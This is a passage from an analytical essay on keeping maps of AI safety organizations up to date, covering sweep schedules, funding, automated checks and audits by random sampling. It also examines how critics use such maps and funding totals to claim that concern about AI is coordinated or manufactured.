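Sweeping quarterly instead of yearly takes 78 more hours a year and leaves 31 fewer stale entries at a typical moment, or about two and a half hours for each stale entry avoided. Sweeping monthly instead of quarterly takes another 208 hours and avoids only seven or eight more, at about 28 hours each. For a map of organizations, quarterly sweeps are a sensible choice.

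Some facts change much faster than others, so the team checks funders' application windows every two weeks. If a funder opens or closes applications four times a year on average, the formula gives a stale share of 37% with quarterly checks and 7% with checks every two weeks. The quarterly figure is somewhat too high, because a funder that closes and reopens applications between checks is listed correctly again, but the difference is still large.

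An editor can estimate *r* by counting corrections. If a sweep finds that *k* of *n* entries have gone stale since the last one, then

*r* ≈ −ln(1 − *k*/*n*) / *T*.

For example, 23 stale entries out of 312 after three months would give an *r* of about 0.31. Counting stale entries separately for funders, training programs and blogs would show which need more frequent checks.

The table assumes that a sweep catches every stale entry, which it evidently doesn't. Suppose it catches only a share *p*. Let *s* be the share still stale just after a sweep, and let *q* = e^(−*rT*). By the next sweep, the stale share has grown to 1 − (1 − *s*)*q*, and the editor misses a fraction 1 − *p* of that. Once the sweeps settle into a steady pattern,

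*s* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*),

and the average stale share is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) / (*rT*).

If an editor misses half of the stale entries in each quarterly sweep, the average share of entries that are stale rises from 4% to 10%. Spending ten minutes on each entry every six months would take the same 104 hours, and the average would be 7% if the editor caught every stale entry. So a team that keeps missing cases like Ought may do better to check entries less often and more carefully.

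### Four ways to handle upkeep

The 2017 landscape is a one-off map, the Shallow Review comes out in yearly editions, and AISafety.com is a database with paid staff. The fourth resource, Longterm Wiki, covers AI safety and related subjects. QURI's founder created it and had language models write all of it, relying heavily on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

The table shows what share of each would be stale in early December 2026 if *r* were 0.3 for all of them.

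| Arrangement | Example | Time without upkeep | Stale share at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off map | The 2017 landscape | Almost 10 years | 95% |
| Yearly edition | Shallow Review 2025 | About a year | 26% |
| Staffed database | AISafety.com map | Up to 3 months, if on schedule | Up to 7% |
| Wiki written with AI | Longterm Wiki | At least 6 months | At least 14% |

The figure for the landscape is clearly too high, since much of the tree still fits the field. Research topics don't close, change their websites or stop taking applications. With an *r* of 0.05, about 39% of the tree would be stale, which seems more plausible. A one-off map is a poor choice for funders but a reasonable one for a subject that changes slowly, and readers can tell from its date that they should treat it as history.

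A yearly edition also ages well because it covers a fixed period. The 2025 review lists what researchers published in a particular year, and that list will still be true in 2030. It becomes misleading only if someone uses it to find out who is working on an agenda now. But an agenda that starts in January may not appear for almost a year, and the team has to find time for a large job every year. A full-time researcher who kept a database of safety papers once told forum readers that new links would continue but the summaries would fall behind, because doing more research seemed a better use of the time.

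A staffed database suits organizations and funders best because staff can correct an entry the day it changes, but it goes out of date soon after the money runs out.

New material cost the least on Longterm Wiki, at about $3 to $6 for a basic page and perhaps $10 to $30 for a better one. Its maker warned that percentages and grades without a citation might well be Claude's guesses. According to the wiki, nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* lists three projects that will keep running and two that will close, and the wiki is in neither group. Even if a model writes every page, someone has to start the model, pay for it and look at the results. For this wiki, that was mostly one person, who later took another job.

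### Who pays and what volunteers can do

The bounty for the 2023 AISafety.world map paid for creating the map but not for maintaining it. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that also maintained lists of communities and training programs, took on that work.

In late 2023, the group applied for money to hire three people for a year. Manifund's *12 months funding for 3 people to work full-time on projects* gives the total as $110,250, including a $30,000 salary for each person. The group had not yet received any funding, and plex, who led it, had worked full-time for three years on savings or other private means. The applicants argued that a professional team could make the resources more reliable.

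Longterm Wiki lists two later grants: $99,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in October 2023 (*1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure*) and $91,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025 (*General support of Alignment Ecosystem Development*). AISafety.com's budget of about $100,000 a year now comes from SFF. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, so the team can't go back to it if SFF stops paying.

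The sweeps are a small part of that budget. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, 1.25 employees work about 2,500 hours, and each hour costs about $40. Quarterly sweeps of the map would take 4% of their time and cost around $4,200 a year, or $13 per entry. The other lists, especially events, would add to this.

AISafety.com also has more than 30 volunteers. They tend to join for a single project, typically in development, design or user research, according to *About us*. Unlike upkeep, such a project ends and gives the volunteer something to show for it. Alignment Ecosystem Development had trouble finding volunteers even for writing. It had built a careers site but hadn't launched it because nobody was handling the content, and plex told a commenter that a paid contractor would get it done much faster.

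Volunteers could still do the sweeps if each had a small share. Twelve people could each check 26 of the map's 312 entries in a little over two hours every three months. Assigning people the countries or subjects they already follow would help, because they would be more likely to know that a group had quietly stopped. A paid employee would still have to remind the volunteers and reassign entries when someone left.

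Volunteers are not the only people who leave. The Manifund application lists among its risks that team members might find something more useful to do, which is the reason QURI's founder gave for leaving. QURI has enough money to keep its software online for at least four more years. A directory could stay online just as cheaply, but if no one checked the entries, readers would still find a working website with old information. The maintainers should at least put a notice at the top when the sweeps stop.

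### Can language models replace sweeps?

The contractor who counted the field for MATS hoped people would find ways to update such maps automatically, perhaps with scraping and language models. AI Safety Tracker's *Sources & transparency* describes an events directory that already does this. Every week, an AI agent searches a set of sources and reports what it changed and why. The maintainers give each source a trust score and sometimes an instruction, such as to filter it aggressively. Events are well suited to automatic updating because organizers announce them with a date, and an entry can be removed without any judgment once its date has passed.

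Organizations are harder to check, and Longterm Wiki's *Elicit (AI Research Tool)* shows one way a check can go wrong. In spring 2026, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 compared a passage about Elicit with the source in its footnote and gave the verdict "contradicted", with 30% confidence. But all five problems it listed were claims the source didn't mention rather than claims it contradicted. At least two of them are true, since Elicit began at Ought and became an independent public benefit corporation in 2023. The citation was poor, but an editor who took the verdict literally would have deleted correct information.

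A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it still could not tell that a small group had stopped work if the group left its website up unchanged. A group can also be active even though its website looks abandoned, and Legal Safety Lab may be an example. In such cases, someone has to write to the group and ask, as the AISafety.com team planned to do with the owners of volunteer projects.

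With Ought, however, a language model might well have done better than the sweeps, because the board's statement is on Ought's website in plain words. The best use of a model is probably to have it read every linked website once a week and send an editor a list of suspected changes, each with the sentence that prompted it. The editor should decide what to change, since models sometimes leave out relevant work and invent details.

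A rough calculation suggests that this would save time. At *r* = 0.3, about 94 of the map's 312 entries go stale each year. Suppose the program catches 70% of these changes and also falsely flags about 2% of entries each week. At five minutes per alert, the editor would need about 33 hours a year. A careful yearly sweep for missed changes would add 26 hours, for a total of about 59. The average stale share would be just under 5%, compared with 4% for quarterly sweeps that take 104 hours.

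The time saved depends heavily on how often the program raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 10% of entries each week, the editor would spend about 140 hours a year on alerts, more than the quarterly sweeps would take. Anyone who wants to replace the sweeps should first run the program alongside them for a few months and count its false alarms and missed changes.

### Why a graveyard is better than deletion

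When an organization closes, an editor can delete its entry or move it to a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. Robertson included a graveyard in the 2025 redesign because the team saw value in keeping those projects viewable, but didn't say what the value was.

The graveyard's most practical benefit is to people who come across an old name. Someone who reads a 2023 post recommending the Long-Term Future Fund may look it up on the map. If the entry is gone, they can't tell whether the fund closed, changed its name or was never listed, and they may suggest adding it. If the entry is in the graveyard, they can see what happened to the fund, and the editors don't have to consider the same suggestion again.

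Keeping closed projects on the map also helps people who want to start something. Someone planning a forecasting platform could learn that QURI tried two, Foretold and Metaforecast, and is winding both down. They could then ask the people involved what went wrong. On a map that shows only active projects, the idea might look new, and any kind of project would appear to have a better record than it does.

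Deleting entries also makes it harder to study the field over time. If a map has 300 entries one year and 310 the next, ten groups may have opened and none closed, or 50 may have opened and 40 closed. A funder would draw quite different conclusions from these two histories, but couldn't tell from the totals which one happened. With closing dates in the graveyard, anyone could count the closures.

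A graveyard entry should give the date of closure, the reason if the founders have stated one, and a link to any successor. It should link to an archived copy of the website, since the original may disappear or someone else may buy the address. After that, it needs hardly any upkeep, because closed organizations rarely change.

Some groups don't belong in the graveyard even though their main work has stopped. Researchers still use QURI's tools, which still run, so the map could list them as resources. Ought needs a label such as "mostly inactive since 2023", with a link to Elicit and a note about its grants if Ought confirms them. Ought's board left open the possibility of resuming activities, and if it does, an editor who had deleted the entry would have to rewrite it.

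## Checking a map and what people conclude from it

Sweeps help a map's editors find what to fix. A reader who only wants to know how far to trust the map can instead check a sample in an afternoon.

1. Read the inclusion criteria and the date. If the makers publish no criteria, write down what the title and introduction promise, and judge the entries by that.
2. Decide what will count as wrong before opening any entry. Dead links, outdated descriptions and organizations that fail the criteria should all count.
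3. Number the entries and let a random number generator pick 50.
4. Check each one against the organization's own site, and look for something the organization did in the past year. If the site leaves doubt, write and ask.
5. Before searching the map, list 20 organizations that ought to be on it, preferably from a source its makers didn't use. Look for them under old names too.
6. Send the makers every error, and check a month later whether they have fixed it.

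The random draw matters because people who browse a map tend to open the entries they recognize, and other visitors have probably already reported the mistakes in those. The list below the AISafety.com map makes the draw easy. The graveyard needs its own sample, to check for projects that are still running.

Suppose 5 of the 50 entries are wrong. The best estimate for the whole map is then 10%, but another draw could easily have turned up three wrong entries or eight. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, its ends are

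(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this comes to (0.138 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 4% to 21%.

On a map of 312 entries, that is 14 to 67 wrong entries, though the real range is slightly narrower because the formula assumes an infinitely large map. At the staleness rate assumed earlier, a map swept once a year and a map swept twice a year would both fall within this range. An audit of 50 entries can therefore identify a neglected map, but it can't show which of two decent maps is more accurate. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many entries, and an auditor who has checked 200 may as well check all 312. Even if all 50 entries are right, up to about 6% of the map could be wrong.

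The search for missing organizations gives an even rougher estimate. If 14 of the 20 are on the map, it covers around 70% of groups like these, but with so few names the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The choice of names matters more than the arithmetic, since famous groups are likely to be on any map. The three groups that a reader noticed were missing from McAleese's table would be a harder test. With a longer second list, the auditor can also estimate how many groups are on neither the map nor that list.

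### Growth

Even if every entry is right, readers can draw a wrong conclusion from the map as a whole. For example, a newer map almost always has more entries, so readers may wrongly conclude that the field has grown.

A genealogy of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 shows the problem unusually clearly. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, papers and grants, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. Excluding funding events, it lists 5 for 2005 to 2012, 33 for 2022 and 2023, and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026.

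The field certainly grew over those years. But the author warns that the height of the charts shows "collection density", meaning how much the author gathered rather than how much happened. For recent years, the author went through original sources several times, in far more detail than the retrospectives offer for the early years. The effect on a chart is a simple multiplication:

recorded growth = real growth × (share of events found in the later year / share found in the earlier year).

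If the field had 50 notable events in 2015 and 50 in 2025, but a mapmaker found 10 from 2015 and 40 from 2025, the chart would show fourfold growth even though the number of events hadn't changed.

The genealogy's count of new organizations has the opposite problem. It lists 24 organizations founded in 2024, which the author calls a record, and only 7 in 2025. Those make up all 31 it counts since the start of 2024, so it has none for the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe. The author found new organizations through an analysis of the field's growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably McAleese's, which came out in September 2025. Few people would have known about a group founded that summer, and the analysis couldn't include later ones. The drop after 2024 probably has more to do with the date of that analysis than with any slowdown.

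Sorting a list of active organizations by founding date makes the field's growth look faster than it was, because the list leaves out groups that have since closed.

Applying one search to every year is fairer. The author ran a single arXiv query, counting each paper once, and found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The number of papers grew about 82% a year, while McAleese estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year. Safety researchers may have become more productive, but it seems more likely that many of the new papers come from people who aren't counted as safety staff, or who have started using the field's vocabulary.

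The choice of keywords can also distort paper counts. When the author dropped the word "interpretability" from one query, that topic's count fell severalfold, because the word had been matching general machine learning papers. The number of papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because the method became a standard way to build commercial models. Whether that counts as growth in safety research depends on the inclusion criteria.

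### Gaps

As on Kirchner's map, an area may be empty because the search was incomplete rather than because no one works on it. The map may also lack a category for the work.

The genealogy's funding data probably omit early grants for evaluations or list them under another heading. The data show no itemized grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million since. But the same table has ARC Evals starting in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, and someone must have been funding them.

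Interpretability has only $1.04 million in itemized grants, and the author calculates that it gets about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from that sum. The grant total leaves out a $50 million venture investment in the interpretability company Goodfire, which the author puts on a separate chart, and anything Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own teams. Another $83.6 million in grants isn't assigned to any research topic, and some of it may have paid for interpretability. A donor who sees only the itemized grants might conclude that the topic is severely underfunded.

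The forum proposal to match organizations to threat models would be a more direct way to look for gaps. The proposal, which drew no comments, would combine an existing list of risks, such as the AI Risk Repository, with an existing map of organizations. The result could be a grid with a row for each organization and a column for each threat.

An editor would probably fill in the grid from websites, which would create false gaps. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Researchers who study AI's effect on elections might be working on this without using the term. An interpretability group might help with both misuse and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only until it can get away with something else. If the group describes its work online only as understanding neural networks, an editor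 might put it in neither column.

The columns also overlap, since deceptive alignment is a kind of misalignment. If the editor put 80 groups in one column and 5 in the other, a funder would learn mostly how the editor had separated the two categories.

The map of work needed to achieve safe AI starts with what ought to be done. It can include a box for work that nobody is doing, so readers can see a gap that a map of existing organizations wouldn't show. But the boxes depend on one person's idea of what safety requires. The mapmaker had spent 6 to 12 months getting to know the field, expected the map to be incomplete and hadn't yet tried to find the missing pieces.

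The maker also mentions shortages that would be hard to see on either kind of map. People in the field have complained of too few mentors and too few people with management, policy or communication skills. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, reported 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship. "Training and education" has more entries than any other area of the AISafety.com map, counting each entry once, so a donor looking for areas with few entries would pass over it even though many people are applying for places.

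A donor who thinks they have found a gap on the map should search for the work under two or three other names, and then ask people working in the nearest area who is doing it. If nobody is, the donor should also ask why. Some areas are empty because people tried the idea and it didn't work.

### Hundreds of groups and a billion dollars

Some of the field's critics also use maps made for newcomers. Soon after Robertson announced the 2025 map, a commenter pointed out that a post in *AI Panic*, a newsletter critical of the field, had just used it.

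Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher behind *AI Panic*, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

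In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, cited her research to argue that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Sacks's argument holds only if the groups share funders, coordinate, and have changed public opinion. The lists and grant records are good evidence that they share funders. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists five gifts from Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's foundation, between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient also helped Redwood Research get started and still funds it. The recipients and the funder disclose this support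 publicly.

The $1 billion total is less reliable. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explains that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Adding it brings either total above $1 billion. But the genealogy on LessWrong records only $39 million in grants from FLI. If the $665 million is what FLI received, the new total combines money FLI holds with money other funders have paid out.

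The phrase "hundreds of groups" is also easy to misread. Roytburg notes that Weiss-Blatt's map includes university labs and blogs as well as nonprofits. The AISafety.com map lists xAI and DeepSeek, so anyone who counted every entry as a doomer group would include both companies.

The way a critic draws shared funding can make it look more sinister than it is. Suppose one foundation funds 100 groups. If the critic draws a line from the foundation to each group, the picture is a star with 100 lines. If the critic instead connects every two groups that share the funder, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 lines, which look like a dense web. Both drawings contain the same information, and neither shows whether any two of the groups have ever spoken.

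### Evidence of coordination

Weiss-Blatt has better evidence than the map. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes years of forum posts in which prominent effective altruists discuss how to present the movement. Many of them wanted to attract the public with global poverty and introduce existential risk later. One wrote in 2011 that a careers group should talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".

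Posts like these show that some people planned their messages together, which a list of organizations can't show. They also show disagreement, because several of the people Weiss-Blatt quotes were uneasy about the tactic. The plan was to keep quiet about AI in public, which fits badly with the idea of a long publicity campaign against AI. Weiss-Blatt does say that AI safety organizations have since tested messages about extinction on people of different ages, education levels and political parties, which is closer to what Sacks has in mind.

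In April 2026, Weiss-Blatt reported that FLI had granted $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. That stated purpose is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone, but it shows only that FLI wanted more cohesion, perhaps because there was little. She also makes exceptions to her top-down account, such as Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that she describes as loosely organized, volunteer-run and without the funding that much of the ecosystem has.

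Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". He added that rich people's belief in a risk is not an argument against it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and wants both AI's benefits and protection from its risks.

These replies don't answer the milder version of Weiss-Blatt's point. A foundation that decides which groups can pay their staff greatly influences which opinions are heard, even if it never tells anyone what to write. Testing this would require comparing the views of the groups it funded with those of the groups it turned down, but most funders don't publish their rejections.

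### Evidence of an effect on opinion

Polls from two countries can't show what caused the difference in results, because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics, recent experience of new technology and much else.

Adelstein objects that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* offers some support. It reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donor-funded warnings of extinction had caused the distrust, we would expect extinction to rank higher. However, Seismic has an interest in showing that the public needs more information. Some of the videos safety groups support are also about jobs, so a campaign could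 raise distrust without raising fear of extinction.

Paid promotion does reach a large audience. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. But the Inquirer describes this kind of spending as a change of strategy. For the previous decade, donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, so much of the spending that critics count wasn't aimed at the general public.

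View counts don't measure whether a video changed anyone's mind, either. A direct test would show the video to a random half of a group of volunteers, show the other half something unrelated, and ask both halves about AI that day and again a month later. It would cost far less than a sponsored episode and be more informative than another map.

### The $43 billion report

Critics' totals got much bigger in 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. By its count, they have deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It puts their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

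About 87% of the headline figure is therefore money that nobody has spent. Much of it depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that leading AI companies lose 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. If all the pledges were in such shares, a fall of that size would cut their value from $37.8 billion to $7.6 billion. A pledge to give money away also doesn't commit anyone to spend it on AI policy.

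The $5.9 billion appears to include all $3.9 billion of Coefficient Giving's grants, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that AI safety received $336 million of the foundation's first $2.8 billion, or 12%. The same share of $3.9 billion would be about $470 million. The share has probably risen since, but even at 30%, about $2.7 billion would have gone to other causes.

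The group's own press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, describes the figures differently from the summary. In it, Buzzetti says the groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but the political giving in the summary is only about a tenth of that. He also applies the 99.8% to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees, while the summary applies it to the whole network. Both could be right, but it is unlikely that the percentage would be the same for each.

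The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive and compares the report to a board covered in red string. It points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI without saying who funds the group. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $125 million in a year from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

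These connections are a good reason to check the report's figures, but they don't make the figures wrong. The one-sided donations, for example, are relevant to any lawmaker who hears that AI safety is nonpartisan. The report also claims that fellowships funded by Coefficient have placed people in Senate offices and several federal agencies. Staff lists and grant records could confirm these placements, which would be better evidence of influence over policy than any total.

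Both sides now pay for political campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group $20 million and had given nothing more as of June. According to the blog post, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Offering money for a particular message is evidence of a coordinated campaign, whichever side does it.

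### The same ties, opposite conclusions

By autumn 2026, the argument had spread well beyond Sacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION* that effective altruists were making a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

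A month later, Williams (2026) made the opposite charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Some facts support this too. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that much of their wealth still depends on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told the Inquirer there was a real risk of people in AI safety being "too cozy" with the companies.

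Lines on a map connecting a donor, a nonprofit and an AI company don't show who influences whom. Finding out requires looking at what the nonprofit did when its mission conflicted with its donor's interests, such as whether it supported a law that would have cost Anthropic money.

Mapmakers can't stop people from misreading their maps, but they could make the funding claims easier to check. The AISafety.com map has no field for who funds an organization. A useful one would list the funder, amount, year and stated purpose of each large grant, with a link to the record. Critics would probably use this information, and they would then be working from correct figures.
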